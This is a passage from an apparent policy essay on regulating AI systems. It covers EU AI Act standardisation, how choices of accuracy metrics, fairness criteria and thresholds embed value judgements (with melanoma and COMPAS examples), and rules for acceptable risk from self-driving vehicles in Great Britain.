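*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that the EU has only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and postponing the requirements does not reduce them. The delay is still somewhat useful, because without standards each company would have had to devise its own proof of compliance, and each authority would have had to judge proofs that were hard to compare. The amendment also obliges the Commission to request further standards that would let a manufacturer satisfy the AI Act and its product law together, although a new request does not speed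 up the drafting.

The extra time weakens protection for the people the requirements are meant to protect. The Act exempts systems already on the market when the requirements begin to apply, as long as their design does not change significantly. The amendment clarifies that this exemption also covers later copies of the same model. A company that lawfully puts a hiring tool on sale in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it to private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements, and postponing the start date increases the number of exempt tools.

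### Procedure in place of a value choice

Even finished standards may not settle the question the Act leaves open. Standards committees work by consensus, and it is easier to agree that a company must set a target than to agree on the target. A standard on human oversight might require the maker to set a target for how often users should catch mistakes, justify it, test the system against it and keep records. A maker could then choose 50%, give brief reasons, pass its own test and conform, which would leave the value judgment about how many missed mistakes are acceptable to the company rather than the committee.

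The only finished standard concerns quality management, which fits this criticism, though a single standard is weak evidence. Bisconti and Galisai, who support standardisation, also accept that general AI standards cannot set thresholds that make sense everywhere, but for a different reason. A miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis, so they want general standards to define the methods and sector standards to set the numbers. A clinical standard, for example, could specify minimum sensitivity and specificity (the shares of sick and healthy patients that the tool classifies correctly) and require the tool's confidence estimates to be reliable across demographic groups.

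This is a good answer for medicine, where a standards committee can build on existing ways of assessing health technology. It is less convincing for hiring or education, which have far fewer established methods to build on. Recruiters have no established standard for how many good applicants they may wrongly reject, and employers who have never measured their own mistakes have little to compare a tool with.

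Defenders of procedural standards can reply that a written procedure at least makes the choice visible. Without one, the 50% might have been an unstated side effect of how somebody laid out the screen. The Delft institute's post similarly argues that if designers state their choices, the people affected can hold them to account. Bisconti and Galisai add that a common format lets an assessor trace each claim to a test report and compare different makers' claims. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) would go further and have developers set out a structured argument that a system is ethically acceptable in its context.

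The value of this reply depends on who reads the record. Among the listed high-risk uses, the Act currently requires outside assessment only for some biometric systems. The maker of a hiring tool assesses its own product and gives its technical documentation to authorities on request, so an applicant rejected because of the 50% will probably never see the figure. An official who does see it needs grounds for calling it too low. The Act provides some by requiring oversight in proportion to the risk, but a standard that let the maker choose the number would not help her. The procedure is better than having no record because it makes it possible to challenge a bad choice, but someone with the power to reject that choice still has to read the record.

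### Who should decide

If CEN and CENELEC committees did set the numbers, private associations would be deciding matters that voters might expect a parliament to decide, such as the permitted share of wrongly rejected job applicants. Companies that sell AI also have good reason to pay their engineers to attend the committee meetings, while few job applicants know that the meetings take place. Van de Poel warns that a compromise reached in any negotiation over values may reflect the views of the powerful and neglect marginalised groups or future generations. The parties may then accept a design that is still morally unacceptable.

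Supporters of the system can point to the public bodies around the committee. Elected legislators wrote the requirements, the Commission decides what to ask for, and its consultants check the result before it gains any legal effect. National delegations draft the text and national bodies vote on it, so no company can push it through alone. Compliance with the standard is also voluntary. Where suitable standards are missing, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", although the amending regulation lists these among the delayed items.

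These safeguards seem weak when a standard has to settle how many people a system may wrong. The consultants check whether a clause matches the law, but if the law is vague, a clause can match it and still set a threshold that suits the industry. Companies are free to ignore a standard, but this freedom has limited value, particularly for a small company that cannot afford to defend its own method. These weaknesses matter little for questions such as the format of a log file, which engineers are the right people to answer.

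Addressing one of these complaints can worsen the other, because a committee can avoid being accused of taking over a political decision by leaving that decision to companies. A public body can resolve this by setting the few numbers that involve most of the value judgement and leaving the measurement methods to the committee. California's DMV did this when it set the 30-second limit itself, so someone who thinks 30 seconds is too long knows which agency to complain to. However, officials may know less than engineers about what is achievable, and a number in a regulation can be slow to change.

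### Voluntary frameworks

In the United States, the best-known general guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework, which has no legal force of its own. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published it in January 2023, four months before the Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC. The framework organises a company's work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Its list of characteristics of trustworthy AI overlaps heavily with the European seven and includes safety, transparency and fairness. NIST deliberately left each company to decide how much risk to tolerate.

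NIST could publish sooner partly because it did not have to match each clause to a statute or win a vote of national bodies. Companies in any country can use its framework. But Di Scala and colleagues reviewed a range of guidelines and assessment tools, including NIST's, and found that such tools concentrate on identifying risks and stay at a high level. A developer of the hiring tool who followed the framework would probably discover that recruiters might trust the ranking too much. She would then have to invent the criterion, the threshold and the test herself.

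Harmonised standards and NIST's framework are both voluntary, but only the standards give a company that follows them a presumption that it has met the AI Act. A company that follows NIST's framework gets a more orderly process and something to show its customers. The EU's own codes of practice also give no presumption of conformity, as the amending regulation confirms. An official can treat a company's NIST paperwork as evidence that it looked for risks, but cannot refuse an approval because the company skipped the framework, unless some other rule or contract requires it.

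## Choosing metrics and thresholds

The AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" (European Commission, *Article 15*), which refers to how well a system performs its intended task. In statistics, accuracy has the narrower meaning of the share of answers that are correct. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that the Commission warned against confusing the two meanings when it requested the standards.

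A maker therefore has to choose which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what value counts as a pass. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that each choice involves a value judgement, even when it looks purely technical. Their main example is software that checks images of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

### Selecting metrics

Suppose a service scans 100,000 moles, of which 200 are melanomas. A program that always answers "no" is right about the other 99,800, so it is 99.8% accurate even though it misses every melanoma. The same accuracy has been claimed for a real skin cancer app, but that figure alone doesn't show that the app can find a melanoma.

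Two better programs, model A and model B, make different kinds of mistake:

| | What it counts | Always "no" | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Misses** | Melanomas the program calls harmless, out of 200 | 200 | 10 | 60 |
| **False alarms** | Harmless moles it flags, out of 99,800 | 0 | 14,970 | 1,996 |
| **Accuracy** | Share of all answers that are correct | 99.8% | 85.0% | 97.9% |
| **Precision** | Share of alarms that are correct | No alarms | 1.3% | 6.6% |
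| **Recall** | Share of melanomas it finds; doctors call this sensitivity | 0% | 95% | 70% |
| **Specificity** | Share of harmless moles it clears | 100% | 85% | 98% |

Ranking the programs by accuracy puts the useless one first and model A, which finds the most melanomas, last. Harmless moles outnumber melanomas 499 to one, so accuracy depends almost entirely on how a program classifies harmless moles. The same problem affects any search for something rare, such as fraud.

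Precision doesn't count the melanomas that a program misses, and recall doesn't count false alarms, so a program that always answered "yes" would have a recall of 100%. A regulator therefore needs at least one metric for each kind of mistake. According to *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), the EU's expert group warned in a footnote to its guidelines that accuracy might not be the most appropriate metric for every application.

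### Balancing the mistakes

Model A finds 50 more melanomas than model B but raises 12,974 more false alarms, or about 260 for each additional melanoma. Model A is therefore better only if one missed melanoma is worse than about 260 false alarms.

Whether a late diagnosis is that much worse than a false alarm is an ethical judgement. Evidence can inform it, for example by showing how often a late diagnosis leads to death and how many false alarms end in a needless biopsy. But no study can measure how many false alarms are as bad as one late diagnosis. False alarms also affect other patients. At a 2022 meeting of advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), officials cited a study in which new patients waited 30 days or more to see a dermatologist. Another 13,000 referrals would lengthen the wait for everyone, including people who have melanoma.

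A hospital that can buy only one of the two models has to choose, even if, as some philosophers argue, no one can weigh a death against the efficient running of a health service. If it buys model B for its fewer false alarms, it acts as if a miss is no worse than 260 false alarms. Specialists' estimates of such ratios vary widely. For tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that a false negative is anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false positive.

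The break-even number also depends on where the hospital uses the software. It equals the difference between the models' false-alarm rates, divided by the difference in their recall, times the number of harmless moles per melanoma:

(0.15 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.70) × 499 ≈ 260

If doctors scan only moles that already look suspicious, perhaps one in ten is a melanoma. With nine harmless moles for each melanoma, the break-even number falls to about five. Almost anyone would then prefer model A, provided that both models do as well on suspicious moles as on ordinary ones. According to the transcript of the 2022 meeting, FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices Panel* (2022), FDA officials said that a screening device might need a different balance of sensitivity and specificity from one that checks a suspicious spot, because any one mole is less likely to be cancerous in screening.

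Makers often combine several metrics into one score, which hides how many false alarms are treated as equal to one miss. In plain accuracy, a miss counts the same as one false alarm. In balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, a miss counts the same as 499 false alarms in this example, so model A scores higher, by 90% to 84%. Model B scores higher on F1, a kind of average of precision and recall, by 0.12 to 0.02. A maker could get either result by choosing the score. Some versions of the F-score let the maker adjust the weights, but the effect is not linear, so an outsider would struggle to work out what value judgement the maker had made. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues consider it more transparent to report each metric separately, though they accept that this only moves the value judgement to the thresholds.

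Another popular metric, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that the software gives a random melanoma a higher score than a random harmless mole. It doesn't depend on the cut-off, the score above which the software raises an alarm. This makes it useful for comparing models during development but less useful for approving one, because the software will be used on patients at one particular cut-off. In a guide for companies, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), gives the example of software that separates false complaints from true ones. AESIA identifies the risk that the software will misjudge a true complaint and the complainant will not get proper treatment, and it selects the area under the curve as one of the metrics. The area under the curve doesn't show how many true complaints the software would reject at the cut-off in use, but recall for true complaints would.

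### Measuring on representative data

Model A's recall of 95% is an average, so the model may still work badly for some groups of patients. Suppose 190 of the 200 melanomas are on light skin and ten are on dark skin, and the model misses six on light skin and four on dark skin. Its overall recall is still 95%, but its recall is 97% for light skin and 60% for dark skin.

The Act partly guards against this by requiring documentation of a system's accuracy for the specific groups on which its maker intends it to be used, according to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page. Testing by group may require sensitive data such as ethnicity. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendment widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias.

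Testers usually try to keep groups in proportion through stratified sampling, which means drawing a test set with the same share of, for instance, women or sick patients as the full dataset. This becomes difficult when testers have to balance several characteristics. Two sexes, four skin types and five age bands make 40 combinations, so 200 melanomas would average five in each, far too few for a reliable rate. A test set can also contain the right share of women and the right share of black patients but hardly any black women, and testers then won't notice if the software fails them.

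The FDA's advisers wanted makers to test every skin type, but would let them collect some of the data on rarer groups after a device went on sale. The FDA's final order on certain skin cancer devices, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (Federal Register, 2026), requires clinical testing across age, body site and skin type. The label must also list groups for whom the maker has not validated the device. Listing these groups is more honest than reporting only average performance, but it helps only if the doctor reads the label and has another way to examine those patients.

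Test data can also differ from the data a model is used on in ways unrelated to the patients. A model tested on images from a specialist's camera may do worse on a family doctor's phone pictures. Training a model on one photograph of a patient and testing it on another may overstate how well it will handle new patients, so it is often better to keep all of a patient's images in either the training set or the test set. Testing only in the laboratory is common enough that *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes an automated tool for finding gaps in AI Act documentation, treats it as a standard type of gap.

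Testers also need to know which moles are melanomas. The FDA's advisers generally favoured laboratory examination of removed tissue, although some would accept expert consensus for certain benign moles. Laboratory examination is more reliable, but doctors rarely remove moles that look harmless. A test set built only from removed moles therefore contains few of the ordinary moles that a screening service would mostly see, so the specificity measured on it may not apply to screening.

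### Setting the threshold

The appropriate threshold depends on what the software replaces. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that software which takes over a dermatologist's yearly check-ups of high-risk patients should outperform dermatologists, while software that only supplements visits to a family doctor could perform less well and still be useful. The maker must also decide whether to compare the software with the average dermatologist or the best one, a question that also arises when driverless cars are compared with human drivers. The FDA's advisers also wanted higher thresholds for software that works alone than for software that assists a doctor, and separate thresholds for each type of user and each type of skin cancer.

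The FDA's order covers devices that help physicians trained in skin cancer decide about a suspicious spot. It requires a sensitivity above 90% for the lesions most likely to spread, unless the maker can justify an alternative on clinical grounds. Most of the agency's advisers thought it needed more information before it relaxed the rules for these devices. The agency disagreed, partly because the devices only assist a physician, but it added the sensitivity requirement in response. If model A's recall held up for the lesions most likely to spread, model A would meet the requirement and model B would not.

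Setting a minimum for one metric gives makers a reason to sacrifice another. A device that flagged every mole would meet any minimum for sensitivity, and some real devices have come fairly close to flagging all of them. Dermatology Times' *AI-Enabled Devices Equip PCPs to Provide Specialty Care* reports that the maker of an earlier melanoma device discontinued it because its specificity was only 10%, which led to unnecessary biopsies.

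A device with low specificity can still be acceptable. DermaSensor, the maker of an FDA-authorised device for family doctors, reports a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 20.7% in a study of 1,579 lesions, which means about ten missed cancers and almost 1,100 false alarms. But the doctors in the study had biopsied all the lesions, so the device would have spared some patients a biopsy, and its sensitivity was higher than the doctors' own 83%. The same specificity would be unacceptable in a service that screened everybody's moles, because it would flag about four in five harmless ones. A regulator can prevent the worst trade-offs by setting a minimum for both metrics, such as 90% for sensitivity and 80% for specificity, and by applying the sensitivity minimum to each patient group as well as to the average.

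The maker should also fix the threshold before the test. Otherwise, a maker whose model reaches 86% can set the threshold at 85% afterwards. The Act likewise requires metrics and thresholds to be "prior defined", according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page. *ComplianceAtlas* treats purely relative targets, such as "better than baseline", as another type of gap.

A threshold fixed in advance can stop being informative once a company works to pass it. The company might try ten versions of its model on the same test images and submit the one with the best score, which will probably be partly due to luck. It might also have the software reject blurred images, which could raise its measured recall while leaving more patients without an answer. To prevent this, a regulator can have someone else hold the test images and use them only once, and can count every rejected image as a referral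 to a doctor.

### When fairness has rival criteria

In the melanoma example, everyone could agree on the metrics and disagree only about their relative importance. With fairness, people may disagree about which metric expresses the principle at all, and it may be impossible to satisfy both sides. The best-known case is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of about 7,200 defendants with their records over the next two years, counting anyone with a medium or high score as flagged. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these results:

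| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| **Reoffended within two years** | 51% | 39% |
| **Precision:** share of flagged defendants who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| **False-positive rate:** share of non-reoffenders whom COMPAS flagged | 45% | 23% |
| **False-negative rate:** share of reoffenders whom COMPAS did not flag | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a higher score. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that precision was about the same for both groups, so a higher score meant the same thing whatever the defendant's race. Both sides had a reasonable idea of fairness, and the data supported both claims.

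Chouldechova showed that this was no coincidence. Let *p* be the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. Let PPV be the precision, TPR the recall and FPR the false-positive rate, which is one minus the specificity. In any group,

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

When two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool with the same precision and recall in both will have different false-positive rates, unless all its flags are correct. For example, a tool might flag 60% of the people who reoffend (its recall), with 60% of its flags being correct (its precision). In a group of 1,000 people where half reoffend, it flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders and 200 of the 500 others, so its false-positive rate is 40%. In a group of 1,000 where 30% reoffend, it flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders and 120 of the 700 others, so its false-positive rate is 17%.

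A regulator could require a false-positive rate of 17% in both groups. But if precision stayed at 60%, recall in the group with the higher base rate would have to fall to 26%, and the tool would miss about three-quarters of that group's reoffenders. The difference in base rates also accounts for much of the gap in false-positive rates in Broward County. If COMPAS had had a precision of 61% and a recall of 60% for both races, its false-positive rates would still have been about 40% and 25%.

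The conflict disappears if both groups have the same base rate, or if the tool never flags anyone wrongly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that estimate probabilities. Their first condition is that the estimates are calibrated, so that in each group about 70% of the people with a score of 70% reoffend. The other two are that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders do too. A tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal, and it can come close only if one of these is nearly true. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so a judge who estimates risks by intuition faces the same conflict.

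No formula can settle which criterion to prefer, so a regulator has to consider what happens to the people the tool flags. Kleinberg and colleagues make a good argument for calibration, that without it a judge would have a reason to treat a black and a white defendant with the same score differently. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica asked readers to consider the defendants whom COMPAS wrongly classified as future criminals. ProPublica's argument is strongest when a flag can keep someone in jail, because false positives then lose their freedom for no good reason. If a flag leads to extra support instead, the false-negative rate matters more, because it measures the share of people needing help who missed out on it.

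A system can also pass a fairness test for one characteristic and fail it for another. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated high-risk, 47.5% of the women reoffended, compared with 61.2% of the men. Northpointe sold a separate risk assessment for women, but Broward County did not use it.

All these figures rest on arrests, which ProPublica could count easily. It wanted to know who committed another crime, but it followed Northpointe's own definition and counted who was arrested for one. If police are quicker to arrest black people for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates reflects policing, and a tool could score well by predicting whom the police will arrest. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affected precision but had little effect on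 the false-positive and false-negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### What to require in writing

For model A, the written record that a regulator requires might look like this:

| Choice | What the maker should write down | Example for model A |
|---|---|---|
| **Selecting metrics** | The harm that each metric tracks, and any serious harm that none of them tracks | Recall for missed melanomas and specificity for needless referrals. No metric for patients' anxiety |
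| **Balancing them** | Each metric separately, the exchange rate between mistakes, and who chose it and why. Where fairness criteria conflict, which one the maker gave up | One miss counts as 300 false alarms, a figure agreed with dermatologists and patients |
| **Measuring them** | Where the data came from, how testers established the right answers, and the results for each group, including groups with too few cases | Images from 12 family practices, checked by biopsy or a year of follow-up. Only ten melanomas on dark skin, so no reliable figure |
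| **Setting thresholds** | The pass value for each metric and group, the reasons for it, and the date it was fixed. Also how many versions the maker tested and how many images the software rejected | At least 90% recall and 80% specificity, fixed three months before a single test |

The missing figure for dark skin should then lead to an exclusion in the intended purpose, or to more testing before approval.

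The Act already requires much of this record. The maker must document its metrics and explain why they suit the system, describe the test data, and keep signed and dated test reports. It must also record any trade-offs it made in choosing technical solutions to meet the Act's requirements. But the documentation list doesn't explicitly require the maker to state how many false alarms it counted as equal to one miss, and the instructions for use have to state only the metrics and the levels of accuracy. A hospital would therefore learn that model A has a recall of 95% and a specificity of 85%, but not that its maker had counted one miss as equal to 300 false alarms. The hospital should be given that number, because a hospital with few dermatologists might reasonably choose a different one.

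## Deciding how safe is safe enough

A screening program with 90% recall still misses one melanoma in ten, and a driverless car that passes all its tests will eventually hurt someone. A regulator needs a rule for how much harm to accept before it can set a threshold. Regulators and safety engineers mainly use four such rules, which can lead to opposite decisions about the same system.

### Four rules for acceptable risk

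British workplace law requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Whoever creates a risk must take every precaution except those whose cost is grossly out of proportion to the harm they would prevent. The rule itself sets no maximum level of risk, so a very dangerous system passes if the cost of making it any safer would be grossly disproportionate.

French railway engineers use a rule called GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good". Under this rule, a new system's total risk may not exceed that of a comparable system already in service.

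A fixed individual-risk limit caps the chance that a system kills any one person in a year. The limit stays the same regardless of the total number of deaths or how cheaply the operator could make the system safer. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has used a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public.

A positive balance of harms requires a system to prevent more harm than it causes, counting everyone it affects. A German government commission on the ethics of automated driving adopted this rule in 2017. GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces, would compare a driverless taxi only with an ordinary taxi. A positive balance also counts the crash avoided when someone who would have driven drunk takes the driverless taxi instead.

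The four services in the table are hypothetical, and each would replace ordinary taxis that kill ten people a year. Each service passes one rule and fails the other three. The limit on individual risk is 1 in 10,000.

| Service | Deaths it causes each year | Deaths it prevents elsewhere | Highest yearly risk to one person | Affordable fix left undone | Only rule that permits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
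| **A** | 12 | 0 | 1 in 5,000 | No | ALARP |
| **B** | 10 | 0 | 1 in 5,000 | Yes | At least as good |
| **C** | 12 | 0 | 1 in 20,000 | Yes | Individual limit |
| **D** | 12 | 5 | 1 in 5,000 | Yes | Positive balance |

Service D kills two more people than the old taxis but prevents five deaths by keeping drunk drivers off the road. Service C is worse than the old taxis and its operator could cheaply improve it, but the risk is spread across so many people that each faces little of it. A limit on individual risk doesn't account for how many people share that risk. If the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, a system with ten million users could kill 1,000 of them annually and still meet it.

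Regulators can close some of these gaps by combining the rules. The Health and Safety Executive, for example, applies ALARP only to risks below its limit, which would exclude service A. But ALARP still requires someone to decide how much to spend on preventing a death, and an "at least as good" rule is only as demanding as the existing system used for comparison. For driverless cars in Great Britain, that system is road traffic, which killed 1,711 people in 2022, according to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles*, the government's response to a safety consultation.

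### The careful and competent driver

Great Britain is now writing its own rule for self-driving vehicles. In January 2022 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on changes to the law, published a joint report that considered three benchmarks:

- **Option A:** as safe as a competent and careful human driver.
- **Option B:** as safe as someone who never causes a crash through their own fault.
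- **Option C:** overall, safer than the average human driver.

Suppose 1,000 drivers cause 50 crashes a year, and 100 of them, who drive drunk, tired or distracted, cause 30 of those crashes. The other 900 cause 20, or about 22 per 1,000 drivers, compared with 50 per 1,000 for all drivers. Option A would require roughly the lower rate. Option B would not allow the car to cause any crashes, although other people could still crash into it.

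The Department for Transport's later consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), reports that everyone who answered the Commissions' consultation wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but that they disagreed beyond that. Some thought even option B was too low. The Commissions concluded that an acceptable level of safety depends on which risks the public will accept, and that this is a political question for ministers.

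Ministers chose option A and asked for views on it in 2022. Officials classed 56% of the 66 relevant responses (about 37) as supportive, 39% (about 26) as opposed and 5% as neutral. Some opponents wanted a stricter standard, and others read it as laxer than the government intended, but none thought it too strict. The responses were few and came from people and organisations that chose to reply, so they are weak evidence of what the public thinks.

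The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 then required the government to write a Statement of Safety Principles with two aims. Self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and their use should make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be. The first is an "at least as good" rule that compares the vehicles with a better-than-average driver, and the second is a positive balance.

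A driverless fleet can be as safe as a careful and competent driver and still increase the number of road deaths. In a hypothetical region, human drivers cover 10 billion miles a year and kill five people per billion miles, or 50 in total. Driverless cars replace them and kill three people per billion miles, the same rate as a careful and competent driver. But the rides are cheap, so people switch from the train, total mileage rises to 18 billion a year, and the cars kill 54 people a year.

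### The ten draft principles

The government published a draft of the statement on 17 June 2026. Ministers must have "particular regard" to it when they decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. In short, the draft says that self-driving vehicles should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to road use
2. stay under control at all times
3. anticipate hazards and respond to them
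4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for everyone
7. interact safely with other road users, especially those most at risk
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. suit the territory where they operate.

Most of these principles describe behaviour rather than results. The department reasons that if vehicles behave as careful and competent drivers do, they will collectively be as safe as those drivers. An examiner can test behaviour before approval, and the bodies responsible for driving tests and vehicle approval have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane-keeping, which would compare the system with a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

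This also fits the phrase's existing legal use. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026), "careful and competent" is the legal benchmark for whether a human driver is driving safely. A court can use it to ask whether a careful driver would have overtaken on a particular bend, but it doesn't establish how often such drivers crash.

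The weak point is inferring safety from behaviour. A driving test works for people partly because someone who handles 40 minutes of traffic well can usually handle more. A machine might pass the same test and then fail to recognise an overturned lorry that any learner would see. The department accepts that automated vehicles may introduce different risks from human drivers. Good behaviour in a test is therefore evidence that a vehicle is safe enough, but its crash record may still be worse than the test suggested.

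The Act would have allowed a standard higher than careful and competent driving. The department decided against one because nobody had defined it, because the new UN driving rules use the same benchmark, and because extra requirements would probably delay approvals. Critics in the consultations called the standard unambitious for machines that never get tired or drunk. It is also hard to reconcile with the government's own road safety strategy, which is based on the idea that deaths and serious injuries are avoidable even though people will always make mistakes.

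The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS (2026). *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), by the transport technology association ITS UK, supported the draft. The Institute of the Motor Industry objected that the draft sets no competence requirements for the people who repair and recalibrate the vehicles. The objection is reasonable, because a car that was safe when approved may not be safe after a mechanic refits its camera at the wrong angle.

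MPs debated the rules on 25 November, but the statement was still a draft two days later, according to *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (Salisbury, 2026). The minister's announcement, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (Lightwood, 2026), says the final version should go to Parliament for approval in 2027. In London, driverless taxi services will also need local consent. *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (London Assembly Transport Committee, 2026) includes road danger among the criteria for giving it, alongside matters such as congestion and accessibility.

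### Why the draft contains no number

Some people had asked for a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance equal to the safest few per cent of them. The Department for Transport gave several reasons for refusing:

- British deployments will be too small for some years to show with statistical confidence whether a vehicle meets the number.
- Collision rates vary between types of road, and local figures are patchy. Some police forces have had problems recording collisions, so local comparisons are unreliable.
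- Collisions become known only after vehicles are on the road, which is too late for the decision to approve them.
- A badly chosen number could be so high that no vehicle could meet it, which would delay the safety benefits.

These are good reasons not to make a collision rate a condition of a vehicle's first approval, but weaker reasons for having no number at all. Ministers must publish a report each year on whether self-driving vehicles are achieving the Act's two aims, and by then the vehicles will have a safety record. The government already has a numerical target for roads as a whole, a 65% cut in deaths and serious injuries by 2035. It could state now what collision rate would count as success or failure once the fleet has driven enough miles. Otherwise, ministers will judge the results of a fleet they approved without having committed to a standard in advance.

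The tenth principle partly specifies the comparison. Human driving data should come from comparable places and from British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. Someone could calculate a benchmark from that description, but official collision records would need to show which drivers were distracted, and drivers have a reason not to admit they were.

### The argument for early approval

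The government's main reason for not setting a higher standard is that delay would lead to more deaths. The best-known version of this argument is *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND. They modelled hundreds of possible futures for American roads. In each, they compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In the long term, early approval saved more lives in every future they explored, and in some it saved more than half a million.

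The reasoning is that a slightly safer car prevents some deaths now, and the better car can replace it when it is ready. If the better car arrives on the same date either way, waiting for it allows those deaths and gains nothing.

To see how much depends on that date, take a country with 4,000 road deaths a year. Early cars, 10% safer than human drivers, would save 400 lives a year if they replaced all other cars. Later cars, 90% safer, would save 3,600 a year and are due in five years. Early approval therefore saves 5 × 400 = 2,000 lives before the better cars arrive. But if it somehow delays them, each year of delay costs 3,600 − 400 = 3,200 lives. The break-even delay is

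2,000 / 3,200 = 0.625 years,

or about seven and a half months. If early approval delays the better cars by longer than that, it costs more lives than it saves.

Even this calculation overstates the case for early approval, because no new car replaces all the others at once. If the early cars covered only a tenth of all miles, they would save 40 lives a year, and delaying the better cars by about three weeks would cancel that benefit. The better cars would also spread gradually, but a delay would postpone every stage of their spread, so in the long run it would lose nearly as many lives as if they had replaced all other cars at once.

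Early approval could delay the better cars if a shocking crash turned the public or a regulator against the technology. Cruise lost its California permit in 2023 after one such crash and its aftermath. Makers might also see less reason to improve a car they can already sell. But driving on real roads could help engineers find faults sooner. If that brought the better cars forward by a year, early approval would save 5,200 lives over the five years instead of 2,000.

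Nobody knows which effect would be larger. Kalra and Groves make a strong case against waiting for a nearly perfect car, but a weaker one for approving a car as soon as it beats the average driver. Their comparison also assumes that the car really is safer, and a regulator would struggle to tell a car that is 10% safer from one that is 10% more dangerous.

British law rules out the most permissive of these policies, because its standard is a careful and competent driver, who is supposed to be clearly better than average. The government has said it could raise the standard as the technology improves. That would give manufacturers a reason to keep improving their cars, which would reduce one of the risks of approving them early.

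### Who bears the risk

All the calculations so far add up deaths without separating drivers and passengers from pedestrians. Suppose that 100 people die each year on a city's roads, 60 of them in cars and 40 on foot. After driverless cars arrive, 25 die in cars and 50 on foot. The total falls by a quarter, but walking has become 25% more dangerous. Both a positive balance and an "at least as good" rule would permit this. An individual limit would prevent it only if some pedestrian's risk rose above the limit.

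The shift in risk to people on foot matters because they neither chose the cars nor ride in them. But a rule that no group's risk may ever rise would let a small increase for one group block a large reduction for everyone else. In the example, the city would have to give up saving 35 lives in cars to avoid ten more deaths on foot. It would be better to treat the increase as a fault to fix, for instance by lowering the cars' speed near crossings, and to refuse approval only if the maker won't or can't fix it.

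The British draft is unclear on this point. Its sixth principle is to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", which suggests that a proportionate increase would be acceptable. The department explains the principle more strictly, saying that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group. Ministers could accept the ten extra pedestrian deaths or treat them as a reason to refuse approval, depending on which version they follow.

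Small groups are the hardest to protect because changes in their risk are hard to detect. A rise from four children killed one year to six the next could easily be chance. People with disabilities may also face risks that the average pedestrian doesn't. Hansard's *Automated Vehicles Bill [Lords] (First sitting) Debate* (2024), the official parliamentary record, shows that Anthony Browne, then a transport minister, accepted that automated vehicles probably could not yet tell blind pedestrians from sighted ones. He said detailed consultation would settle what the standard meant in practice.

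The government then called for evidence in 2025. According to the Department for Transport's summary of the responses, *Automated vehicles* (2026), 65 organisations replied. Nine were insurers and none was a disability group.

### Whether people expect more of machines

The government also commissioned workshops with members of the public, described in the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026). The researchers held six, with 84 people in total, in Leicester, Stirling and the Norfolk village of Acle and its surroundings. In each place, drivers and non-drivers met separately. Participants heard from an expert, discussed road casualties and worked through scenarios, such as a child in the road.

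The share of participants who called "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards. Most rejected the average driver as a benchmark. One rural non-driver said the technology has "got to be the best". Some rural drivers thought it should make no mistakes, but accepted that human drivers nearby would make this impossible.

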